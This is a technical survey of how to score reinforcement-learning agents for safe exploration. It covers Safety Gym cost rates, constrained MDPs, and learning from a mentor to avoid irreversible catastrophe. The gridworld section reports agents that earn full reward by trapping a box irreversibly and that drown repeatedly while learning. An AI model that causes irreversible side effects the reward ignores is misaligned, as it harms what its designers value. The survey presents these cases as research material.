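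Adding bits of information to reward at a fixed rate seems to make a poor score. Kandemir and Çelikok show that the total information an agent gains about its environment grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes, while regret in hard environments grows at least as the square root. Ignoring constants, going from 100 episodes to 10,000 doubles the information and multiplies the regret by ten. The same exchange rate would therefore give exploration much more weight in a short evaluation than in a long one.

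The choice of target should depend on what happens after the evaluation. If the task is fixed, the relevant information is about the best action. Russo and Van Roy prove that an agent that always maximises this information has simple regret of at most $\sqrt{\lambda H/T}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest value that the lowest available information ratio takes. Broader knowledge of the environment is worth more if somebody will choose a new task after seeing the data, as in the health app whose designers changed the reward between deployments.

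Information gain also penalises prior knowledge. An agent that knows the good arm from the start gains 0 bits in the 100-arm bandit but collects the full reward. To avoid this, an evaluator can score the agent's final uncertainty instead of how much it fell.

### Measuring uncertainty from predictions

All these calculations assume the evaluator can read the agent's beliefs. Most agents are neural networks that don't store an explicit probability for each possible environment. O'Donoghue calls accurate uncertainty estimates from such networks a "holy grail" of deep learning research.

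If the evaluator built the environments, one solution is to ignore the agent's beliefs and calculate what an ideal observer would have learned from the same observations. This measures how informative the agent's actions were, but not whether the agent understood the results. If an agent takes the revealing action and receives a reward of 0.0125 but fails to work out that arm 40 is the good one, it is still credited with 6.64 bits.

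To find out what the agent learned, the evaluator can ask it for predictions and check them against the truth. Measuring the fall in the predictions' entropy isn't enough, since an agent can become certain of something false. Suppose an agent starts with 1 per cent on each of the 100 arms and ends with 90 per cent on one of them and the rest spread evenly. Its entropy falls by 5.5 bits whether or not it has picked the right arm. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to the truth. If the agent is right, that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.9, a gain of 6.5 bits. If it is wrong, the probability falls to about 0.001, a loss of 3.3 bits. An agent that is right in 90 per cent of such cases gains 5.5 bits on average, so the two measures agree on average for a well-calibrated agent.

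Separate predictions still can't distinguish ignorance from chance. One agent might believe a coin is fair, while another believes it has either two heads or two tails but doesn't know which. Both give a 50 per cent chance of heads on the next toss. They differ only in their *joint predictions*, which cover several outcomes together. The first agent gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the second gives it 1 in 2. If the coin does have two heads, the first agent's logarithmic loss over those ten tosses is 10 bits and the second's is 1 bit. If the coin is fair, the ten tosses will almost certainly include both heads and tails, which the second agent considered impossible, so its loss will be infinite.

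Joint predictions also show how much an agent expects to learn from an action. For the agent that believes in the trick coin, the first toss determines the second, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. For the agent that believes the coin is fair, it is zero. An evaluator can calculate the mutual information between an inspection and later outcomes in the same way, without access to the agent's internal beliefs. This is easy with an ensemble of networks, like the one in Bootstrapped DQN. Each network gives a probability for the whole sequence, and the evaluator averages these probabilities. If half the networks are sure of heads and half are sure of tails, the average for ten heads is 1 in 2. Averaging the networks' predictions for each toss first would give 1 in 1,024, because it treats the tosses as independent.

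Ten tosses already have 1,024 possible results, so a list of joint outcomes soon becomes too long to write down. But the evaluator needs only the probability the agent gives to the sequence that occurred. The evaluator can ask for one prediction, reveal the outcome, ask for the next, and multiply the probabilities the agent gave to the outcomes that occurred. This also tests whether the agent learns from what it sees. The predictions must still be about the right target, because an agent could predict the television perfectly and know nothing about the maze.

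## Safety Gym and the AI Safety Gridworlds: counting harm done while learning

Information metrics measure what an agent learned, but not what it damaged while learning. Reward may also omit this damage, as in the earlier example of an unfamiliar option that breaks a tool. Researchers have tried to account for harm either by scoring the agent with a second function hidden from the agent or by reporting harm as a separate number alongside the reward.

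### A score hidden from the agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid tasks, each with two scoring functions. The agent observes and learns from the *reward function*. The *performance function* is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want, including safety. Tasks where the two functions differ are *specification problems*, because the reward omits something that matters, and tasks where they are identical are *robustness problems*.

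In most of the tasks, each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 50. In one specification problem, a box blocks the direct route. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it cannot be moved again, or take a longer route that keeps the box movable. The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner, but the reward function does not. A detour of fewer than ten extra steps therefore raises the agent's performance and lowers its reward.

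Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow (an improved version of DQN). Both learned to earn high reward without accounting for where the box ended up, so an evaluator who looked only at reward would have thought they had solved the task.

Leike and colleagues accept that judging an agent by a rule it cannot see can seem unfair, but they expect the same situation to arise in practice, and they think general habits such as preferring reversible actions could help. The hidden score doesn't favour inaction, since an agent that stands still for all 100 steps of an episode gets −100, far less than one that traps the box and reaches the goal.

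The performance function is in effect a corrected reward function, so regret calculated from it ranks agents in the same order as their total hidden performance score.

### Island Navigation

Another task, Island Navigation, shows that a correct reward may not be enough. A robot must cross an island to reach a goal without entering the water, which would break the robot and end the episode. This is a robustness problem, so the reward and performance functions are identical. At each step the robot also observes its distance from the nearest water, and the designers want that distance to stay above zero even during learning.

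A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but they entered the water more than 100 times first. Neither had a mechanism for using the distance reading.

Those failures barely reduced the robot's reward. Training lasted a million steps. If a robot spent all of them on four-step trips to the goal, each worth 46 points, a hundred drownings would lower its total reward by less than 0.1 per cent. That loss is acceptable in a simulator. If each drowning destroyed a real robot, the designers would need a far larger penalty, or a separate count of drownings such as the one Leike and colleagues plotted.

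These results are now historical. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports average rewards of about 45 to 46 on Island Navigation, which is possible only if agents rarely drowned in the scored episodes. These averages exclude any drownings before those episodes.

### A limit instead of a fine

The usual way to handle harm separately is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost function to the ordinary reward function, along with a limit $d$ on the expected cost per episode. If $J_r(\pi)$ is a policy's expected reward and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected cost, the problem is

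$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \leq d$$

The alternative to a constraint is a single score, $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$, in which $\lambda$ is a fixed fine for each unit of cost. OpenAI's example, quoted by VentureBeat (2019), is a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and is fined for collisions. If the fine is fixed and the car earns enough per trip, it may still collide often. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

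Suppose a taxi earns 10 points and has 4 minor collisions a week if it drives fast, or earns 6 points and has 1 collision if it drives slowly. With a fine of 2 points per collision, driving slowly is better, by 4 points to 2. If fares double, driving fast is better, by 12 points to 10, and the taxi has four times as many collisions under the same fine.

A limit of 2 collisions a week has the same effect at either fare. The best policy that meets it drives fast with probability 1/3 and slowly otherwise, which gives 2 collisions and 7.33 points on average at the original fares. No fixed fine reliably produces this mixture. The taxi always drives fast if the fine is below 4/3 points per collision and always drives slowly if it is above that. At exactly 4/3, both speeds score equally well.

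A fine is still the better choice when it matches the harm done. If a collision does 2 points' worth of damage and nothing more, the taxi should drive faster when fares double, and a limit would prevent that. A limit makes sense when the evaluator does not want higher earnings to justify more collisions.

### Safety Gym's three measurements

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated robot tasks designed around such limits. OpenAI said it hoped for algorithms that are safe even during learning, like a car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 constrained environments that combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots travel to a place, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving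 objects. Any step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1.

For every training run, Ray and colleagues report the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode and the *cost rate*. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and training lasts $T$ steps, the cost rate is

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

Ray and colleagues call this a measure of "safety regret". The agent is in effect compared with a robot that never does anything unsafe. That robot's total cost is 0, so the agent's total cost is its regret, and dividing by $T$ gives the average regret per step. The reward and cost at the end of training are closer to simple regret.

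Suppose two robots train for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Robot A has 200 unsafe steps in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 10 in each one after that. Robot B has 25 in every episode. At the end of training, A looks safer, with 10 unsafe steps per episode against B's 25. But over the whole of training, A has taken 290,000 unsafe steps and B only 250,000, so their cost rates are 0.029 and 0.025.

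The ranking depends on how long the robots train. Over 20,000 episodes, A's cost rate falls to 0.0195 while B's stays the same, so A ranks first even though its bad start was just as harmful. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can average away early harm. Evaluators should compare cost rates over equal numbers of steps, or report total cost as well.

Ray and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which received no information about costs. They also tested "Lagrangian" versions of both, which raise the penalty when cost exceeds the limit and lower it when cost is below. The fifth algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), is designed to stay within the limit at every update. The table shows averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

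| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The agents' order by reward is almost the reverse of their order by safety. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the limit above every agent that doesn't, so the two Lagrangian methods come first despite having the lowest rewards. Neither ranks above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher reward and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

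The results for Doggo, a four-legged robot, show why an evaluator still needs the reward. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit almost exactly, but its final reward was 0.0 on this scale. Plain PPO had learned to make the robot walk, while PPO-Lagrangian was safe largely because it failed at the task. Ray and colleagues caution that they tuned the algorithms by hand and ran each one only three times per environment, so small differences between algorithms mean little.

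### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

The cost rate adds up every unsafe step, including those within the limit. An evaluator may instead want to know how far an agent went over the limit. Let $C_k$ be the expected cost of the agent's policy in episode $k$. There are two ways to total the violations over $K$ episodes:

$$V(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - d) \qquad\qquad V_+(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, C_k - d)$$

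If an agent is 5 over the limit in one episode and 5 under it in the next, $V$ is $5 - 5 = 0$ and $V_+$ is $5 + 0 = 5$. After 1,000 episodes of this, $V$ is still 0 and $V_+$ is 2,500. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) call this problem with $V$ "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*.

Reward regret can cancel in the same way. In ordinary problems no policy has a higher expected reward than the optimal one, so regret is never negative. In a constrained problem, regret is measured against the best policy that obeys the limit, and it can be negative because an unsafe policy can earn more. Suppose the taxi drives fast for one week and slowly for the next two. It earns 22 points and has 6 collisions, the same totals expected from the best compliant policy over three weeks. If gains in one week offset losses in another, both regrets are 0, even though the taxi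 had twice the permitted number of collisions in the first week. If they don't, the violation is 2 collisions and the reward regret is 2.67 points, from the two slow weeks.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) bounds how much reward regret such rounds can offset. A policy can earn more than the best compliant one only by exceeding the limit, and the extra reward is at most a fixed exchange rate times the excess. For the taxi, the rate is 4/3 points per collision. Its fast week has 2 collisions over the limit and earns 2.67 points more than the compliant average, the largest gain the bound allows.

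Cancellation also affects real algorithms. Efroni and colleagues proved bounds on $V_+$ for methods that solve the whole constrained problem before each episode. For Lagrangian methods, which need less computation and are used in most practical systems, they could only bound $V$. These methods tend to oscillate, with the penalty rising until the policy is overly safe, then falling until it is unsafe again.

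In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues added terms to the objective that damp these swings. They tested the new method on small, randomly generated problems in which reward conflicted with safety. The older method kept violating the limit throughout, while the new one stabilized. The older method still scored better on the total that let violations cancel, and the new one scored better on the total that did not.

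The new method's proven guarantee is weak. The bound on total violation over $K$ episodes grows as $K^{0.93}$, so running 10,000 times as many episodes only about halves the bound on the average violation. If the bound on the total grew as $\sqrt{K}$, the bound on the average would fall by a factor of 100. Müller and colleagues got better results in simulations than the theory predicts, but they chose the settings by experiment instead of using those in the proof.

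Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, have since improved the safety guarantee. Their algorithm uses a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it as the agent learns. The total violation $V_+$ then grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes $T$, but the bound on reward regret grows as $T^{5/6}$. Some other recent methods achieve $\sqrt{T}$ bounds on both reward regret and violations, but they don't guarantee that the policy itself converges.

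### Which costs to count

Counting only violations can reverse a ranking by cost rate. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, one robot has a cost of 20 in every episode, and another alternates between 0 and 35. The second robot has the lower average cost, 17.5, but it exceeds the limit by 10 in every other episode, while the first never exceeds it.

Ray and colleagues prefer to count all costs because equal totals usually mean equal amounts of risk, though they concede that a run with large swings is clearly less desirable than a steady one with the same cost rate. Zuo and colleagues prefer to count violations, and give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches of a threshold may cause irreversible harm. The right measure depends on the kind of harm. If every broken vase is as bad as the last, the robot that breaks fewer is better, but when a patient tolerates a dose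 only up to some level, the evaluator should measure how far each dose exceeds it.

Reward differs from safety because a taxi can make up lost earnings in a later week. Müller and colleagues mention the option of letting gains and losses cancel for reward but not for safety, which seems sensible for most evaluations.

Neither total accounts for harm that depends on chance. $C_k$ is an expected cost, so a taxi with a random 1 in 3 chance of driving fast each week has a violation of 0 even in weeks when it drives fast and has 4 collisions. A taxi that drives fast every third week on a fixed schedule has the same average number of collisions but a positive $V_+$. To penalise both, an evaluator must apply the limit to actual collisions.

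Even without cancellation, a sum treats one violation of 10 as equal to ten violations of 1. Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing the Regret*, study a way to weight them differently in bandits. They apply a function $g$ to the regret of each pull before adding up. If $\Delta_t$ is the gap between the best arm's average reward and that of the arm pulled at step $t$, then

$$R_T^{g} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(\Delta_t)\right]$$

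With $g(x) = x^2$, an agent that makes one mistake of size 10 has a squared regret of 100, and an agent that makes fifteen mistakes of size 1 has a squared regret of 15. Their ordinary regrets are 10 and 15, so the ranking reverses. This can happen within a single environment because squared regret, unlike ordinary regret, is not a constant minus the total reward.

Some choices of $g$ make the measure useless. If $g(0)$ is positive, for example, even pulling the best arm adds to the regret at every step. Under a mild condition on $g$, Mussi and Metelli prove that the regret of an unmodified version of UCB grows as slowly as possible for a given bandit, up to constant factors. The function only changes how much each arm's pulls count, and UCB already pulls every inferior arm about as rarely as a reliable algorithm can. So an evaluator who is worried about large mistakes may choose a different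 $g$ without needing a new algorithm. But the measure is still calculated from gaps in reward, so it doesn't count harm that the reward omits.

### Staying close to a known baseline

*Conservative bandits* limit losses during learning by comparing the agent with a baseline policy whose reward is acceptable. At every moment, the agent's total reward must be at least a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned by then. The agent follows the baseline to build up a surplus above this minimum, which it can then risk losing when it explores.

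In the example from the first section, the familiar option gives 0.6 per step and the unfamiliar one gives either 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose the agent must always have at least 90 per cent of the baseline's total, or 0.54 per step. Each familiar step adds 0.06 to its surplus, while a bad result from the unfamiliar option would use up 0.44. So the agent has to take the familiar option eight times before it can try the other. In a five-step evaluation it never explores. In a longer one, it earns 1.2 points less on average than an agent that tries the unfamiliar option immediately.

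The delay keeps the user from losing too much reward at any point, but it doesn't protect the tool that the unfamiliar option might break unless the damage counts as lost reward. According to Efroni and colleagues, such algorithms have strong guarantees but perform poorly in practice because they are too conservative.

### Safety in every episode

Müller and colleagues point out that an agent in an unknown environment cannot avoid all violations without further assumptions, because it may have no way to know that an action is unsafe before trying it. At best, it can make unsafe episodes rare. It can be guaranteed safe from the first episode only if it starts with prior knowledge.

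*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) provides that knowledge as a cautious policy that is known to be safe but earns less than the best reward. At every step, its agent, SOOPER, explores unless doing so might exceed the cost limit, in which case it follows the cautious policy. To decide, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking one more exploratory action and then switching to the cautious policy. With a limit of 25, the agent may explore if the cost so far is 18 and the estimate is 6, because the sum is 24. If they later reach 19 and 6.5, the sum is 25.5 and the agent must switch, but it can explore again if the sum falls back below 25.

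The agent also practises in a simulation built from its own data, where it can try dangerous actions without harming anything. A simulated episode ends when the agent would have had to switch to the cautious policy, and the agent then receives an estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. This encourages the agent to find safe behaviour that does better than the cautious policy.

Wendl and colleagues calculate cumulative reward regret while requiring the policy to meet the cost limit in every episode, so a safe episode can't make up for an unsafe one. They prove that SOOPER meets this requirement with high probability and that its regret is bounded. They contrast it with an earlier method, ActSafe, which is also safe throughout but has a guarantee only on simple regret, so it may earn very little reward while exploring. Cumulative regret includes the reward an agent loses by falling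 back on the cautious policy too often.

In reported tests that included Safety Gym and a physical robot, SOOPER was also safer and earned more reward than competing methods. However, its guarantee depends on the cautious policy being safe, on the agent's model giving accurate margins of error, and on known limits to how abruptly the environment can change. If an evaluator cannot check these conditions, the recorded costs are better evidence than the theorem.

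### Who decides what counts as harm

All these measures require someone to specify the cost. Critics of constraints object that a designer who forgets to penalise something in the reward can just as easily leave it out of the cost. In the easier version of Safety Gym's navigation task, for example, the robot can hit a vase at no cost. The designers did this deliberately, but a robot with a cost rate of 0 may still have hit the vase in every episode.

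A cost function can also hide a trade-off between harms. In the Safety Gym experiments, a step has a cost of 1 whether the robot touches a vase or collides with a moving object. A robot that avoids two vases by hitting one moving object therefore improves its score. Safety Gym also records each kind of cost separately, so evaluators can weight them differently.

Hidden performance functions have the same weakness. In one of the original gridworlds, a robot that drinks whisky gets 5 points and then moves mostly at random. Leike and colleagues counted those 5 points towards its performance. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version of the task in which the hidden function subtracts them. Two robots that reach the goal with equal reward, one after drinking the whisky and one without drinking it, would tie under the first rule but differ by 5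 points under the second.

Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human feedback, just as they can learn rewards. They also conjecture that costs transfer better between tasks than rewards do, though their experiments don't test this. For example, a robot that switches from assembling one product to another needs a new reward function but can keep the rule against hitting people.

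The case for separate costs is stronger for reporting results. If an evaluation publishes reward and each kind of harm separately, a reader who thinks a collision is ten times worse than a broken vase can recalculate the ranking. The reader can't do this from a single combined score, because it doesn't show how many of each there were.

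## The Heaven or Hell problem: regret when mistakes cannot be undone

A taxi that has too many collisions one week can drive more slowly the next, but an agent cannot recover from some mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent must choose between two actions it knows nothing about. One leads to a state that always gives high reward and the other to a state that always gives low reward, and the agent can never leave either.

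Suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1, each step in Hell gives 0, and the evaluation covers the 1,000 steps after the choice. If each action is equally likely to be the good one, the agent's expected regret is 500 however it chooses. Randomising can't bring its worst-case expected regret below 500. If it takes the first action with probability $p$, its expected regret is $1{,}000(1-p)$ when the first action is the good one and $1{,}000p$ when the second is, and the larger of these is at least 500. In Deep Sea, a bomb subtracts one point and the environment resets, whereas here the loss from a wrong choice grows in proportion to the horizon.

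*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same point with two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads to a trap.

All unaided agents have the same expected score in this problem, so no metric can be used to identify a careful one. Whether the agent lands in Heaven or Hell, its choice gives it one bit of information. In Hell that bit is useless, because the agent learns which action it should have taken but can no longer take it. An agent that could get the same bit from a mentor before choosing would avoid all 500 points of expected regret.

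### Regret measured from the agent's own position

Changing the comparator preserves the ranking of agents only if the comparator's total reward doesn't depend on what the agent did. Many theorists drop this condition by starting the comparator from whatever state the agent has reached and asking whether the agent could do better from there. All actions in Hell are equally bad, so an agent there has zero regret by this measure.

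Kosoy describes a version of regret that divides time into episodes without resetting the environment. The comparator follows the agent's policy in all previous episodes and the optimal policy in the current one. With 100 episodes of ten steps each, an agent that enters Hell in the first episode has a regret of 10 for that episode and 0 for each of the other 99.

| Where the comparator starts | Regret of an agent in Heaven | Regret of an agent in Hell |
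|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 0 | 1,000 |
| In the agent's state at the start of each ten-step episode | 0 | 10 |
| In the agent's state at every step | 0 | 0 |

The agents' total rewards are 1,000 and 0 in every row. With the comparator in the last row, regret no longer ranks the agents in the same order as reward, and an evaluator could not use it to tell which agent is in Heaven and which is in Hell.

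Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts that show where the difference comes from. Let $\pi^m$ be the comparator's policy, $s_t^m$ the states it would have visited, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ the agent's states and actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t))\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

is the agent's full regret. The first term measures how much worse the agent's states are than the comparator's, and the second how much worse its actions are in the states it reached. An agent in Hell has a regret of 1,000 from its states and 0 from its actions. Starting the comparator in the agent's own state at every step amounts to keeping only the second term.

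That is a reasonable score for a robot sent to repair a factory that somebody else wrecked, but a poor one for the agent that wrecked it. It is harmless in a bandit, where no action affects what the agent can do later. According to Kosoy, algorithms designed for low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

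### Multiplying the chances of survival

Even with the right comparator, adding up losses can hide how likely a disaster is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and let the payoff $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding one at step $t$, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through the whole evaluation is the product of the payoffs:

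$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a nearly perfect average payoff, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37 per cent. Safety Gym's cost rate, also an average per step, would make such an agent look equally good.

The sum and the product can also disagree about which of two agents is better:

| Payoffs over 1,000 steps | Average payoff | Chance of survival |
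|---|---|---|
| 0.999 at every step | 0.9990 | 37% |
| 0.2 at one step, 1 at all the others | 0.9992 | 20% |

The second agent has the higher average but is more likely to cause a catastrophe. If survival is all that matters, the product is the right score.

Avoiding catastrophe also requires much more of a learning algorithm. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, an agent can risk only about 1 in 100,000 per step, and for a million steps the limit is about 1 in 100 million. In an ordinary bandit, theorists accept total regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$, because the average regret per step then falls to zero. If the summed risk of catastrophe grew this way, averaging 1 per cent per step over 10,000 steps, the agent would have almost no chance of surviving.

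Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for *subconstant* regret, which means the agent's total excess risk over the mentor's must approach zero as the horizon grows. The agent can't undo a risk it has already taken, but it knows the horizon in advance, so it can be more careful at every step of a longer run. For example, it might take a total risk of 10 per cent over 10,000 steps and 1 per cent over 100 million.

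### A mentor is not enough

The agent gets its information from a *mentor*, such as a doctor who supervises a surgical robot. At any step, the agent may ask what the mentor would do and then do it. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own, so an agent that always asks has zero regret. To rule out that strategy, Plaut and colleagues also require the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero. They score regret and the number of queries separately. An evaluator could combine them by adding a penalty for each query, as some scoring rules do for abstention, but the 2025 paper notes that it is unclear how to set the penalty.

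The agent also has to apply the mentor's advice to new situations, because in the real world it rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which limits how much worse it can be to use advice from a similar situation. If $x$ is the current situation and $x'$ an earlier one, then

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|$$

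for some constant $L$. Their example is a spot on an X-ray. What a doctor recommends for a spot of 3 millimetres is probably also safe for one of 3.1 millimetres. If the cancer risk in fact jumped at 3 millimetres, the assumption would fail for a system that represented size as a single number. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better representation would treat the two spots as dissimilar, but this means that whoever builds the representation must already know a good deal about where the dangers are.

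The 2024 paper proves that even with a mentor and local generalization, any algorithm whose share of steps spent querying the mentor approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments where the mentor is perfectly safe. In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between two actions. The range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, and asking the mentor about one section reveals nothing about the others.

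Suppose the agent has a million steps and 1,000 queries, there are 10,000 sections, and $L = 1$. The queries cover at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, the agent has to guess, so it takes the risky action on about 450,000 steps. The average risk on each of those steps is 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With fewer sections, the agent could ask about all of them. With many more, local generalization would make the wrong action almost harmless, because the safe action is never far away. If there were as many sections as steps, an agent that always chose wrongly would still have at least a 61 per cent chance of surviving.

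An agent that may hold back instead of asking faces similar limits. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that decides for each input whether to commit to an action. An algorithm that always commits on the first round to learn what happens can have infinite expected regret, because losses may grow without limit as inputs become less familiar. When every input is far from familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to find out where committing would help, so its regret can't grow more slowly than the horizon.

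### When the mentor's policy is learnable

In the impossible case, the mentor follows a separate, arbitrary rule for every section. Plaut and colleagues exclude this case with a third assumption, that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes.

Two numbers measure how simple a class of policies is. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, whereas in the impossible case the VC dimension equals the number of sections. A finite VC dimension is enough if chance plays some part in which situations arise. If an adversary can choose the situations exactly, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which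 is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

The algorithm in the 2025 paper works as follows:

1. It gives a weight to each candidate policy and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. It looks for an earlier situation, within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, in which the mentor recommended the same action.
3. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, follows the advice and stores the answer.
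4. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action.
5. At randomly chosen steps it asks anyway, and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the mentor.

The random questions limit how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose $L = 1$, a single number describes each situation, and the agent has a million steps. The theory sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 and the number of random questions at about 32,000. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent takes about 32 wrong actions. Each adds at most 0.001 to the agent's risk, so together they add at most about 0.03. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would make each wrong action safer but require more questions, because fewer situations would count as familiar.

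Plaut and colleagues reach this result through *reductions*, each of which turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one. They start with an ordinary learning algorithm that sees the correct action after every step. The first reduction lets it learn from random questions alone. If the agent asks on one step in 32, it may make up to about 32 times as many mistakes, because it gets feedback that much less often. The second reduction adds the distance check so that the algorithm also avoids catastrophes.

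### From survival to reward

The 2024 paper covers only survival, which an agent may achieve by doing nothing. In the third reduction, Plaut and colleagues prove that their agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in a Markov decision process that never resets. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state and then follows its own path, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven incurs the full regret.

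The third reduction doesn't change the algorithm. Because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never sees a payoff, its behaviour can't depend on what the evaluator counts as a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including those that count missing an opportunity the mentor would have taken. An agent that met the guarantee for all these definitions would have to reach much the same states as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues stress that avoiding one particular catastrophe would not be enough.

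If the agent's total excess risk is at most $R$ under all these definitions, its regret in reward is at most $(T+1)R$. Roughly speaking, $R$ limits the chance that the agent departs from the mentor's path, and a departure costs at most one point per step. When $n$ numbers describe each situation, the bounds grow as

$$\text{regret} \sim T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} \qquad \text{queries} \sim T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

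up to constants and logarithmic factors. For $n = 1$ and 10,000 steps, both are about 1,000. Over 100 million steps, both are about a million, so average regret and the share of steps with a query fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

With more dimensions, the guarantee becomes too weak to use. For $n = 10$ and a million steps, the same formula allows the agent to ask the mentor on 53 per cent of steps, and it would take $10^{22}$ steps to bring this down to 10 per cent. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which they call a major open problem. They suggest that data collected before deployment could greatly reduce the number of queries.

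### Learning from a mediocre but safe advisor

Kosoy had already combined low regret with occasional requests for help in environments with a finite number of states. Her agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. The advisor may choose badly as long as it never enters a trap and, in every state, has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action.

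As with Thompson sampling in Deep Sea, the agent acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it hasn't yet discarded. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent lets the advisor act instead. If every remaining hypothesis allows that the advisor might take the action, the agent treats it as safe.

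This lets the agent do better than its advisor. An advisor who chooses at random among safe actions shows which ones are safe, and the agent can then find out for itself which is best. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, so an agent that always defers to a mediocre advisor has high regret. The same agent has no regret in the mentor-based papers, which compare it with the mentor.

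Kosoy discounts later rewards instead of fixing a horizon. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The bound on regret grows with the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the bound on the number of times the agent defers grows with the 1/4 power. Ignoring constants, an effective horizon of 10,000 steps gives bounds of about 1,000 on regret and 10 on deferrals. The constants are large, though, and a hundredfold increase in the number of hypotheses raises both bounds at least a thousandfold. Updating beliefs over a realistic range of hypotheses may also be computationally infeasible.

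Maillard and co-authors (2019) let the agent ask for *rollouts*, which show what happens when someone else acts from the current state. According to Plaut and colleagues (2025), this method needs no Bayesian beliefs, but its bounds depend on a number that roughly captures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to the horizon. Plaut and colleagues also object that an agent can eventually ask about every state in a finite environment, but not in the real world.

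### Is safe exploration just low regret?

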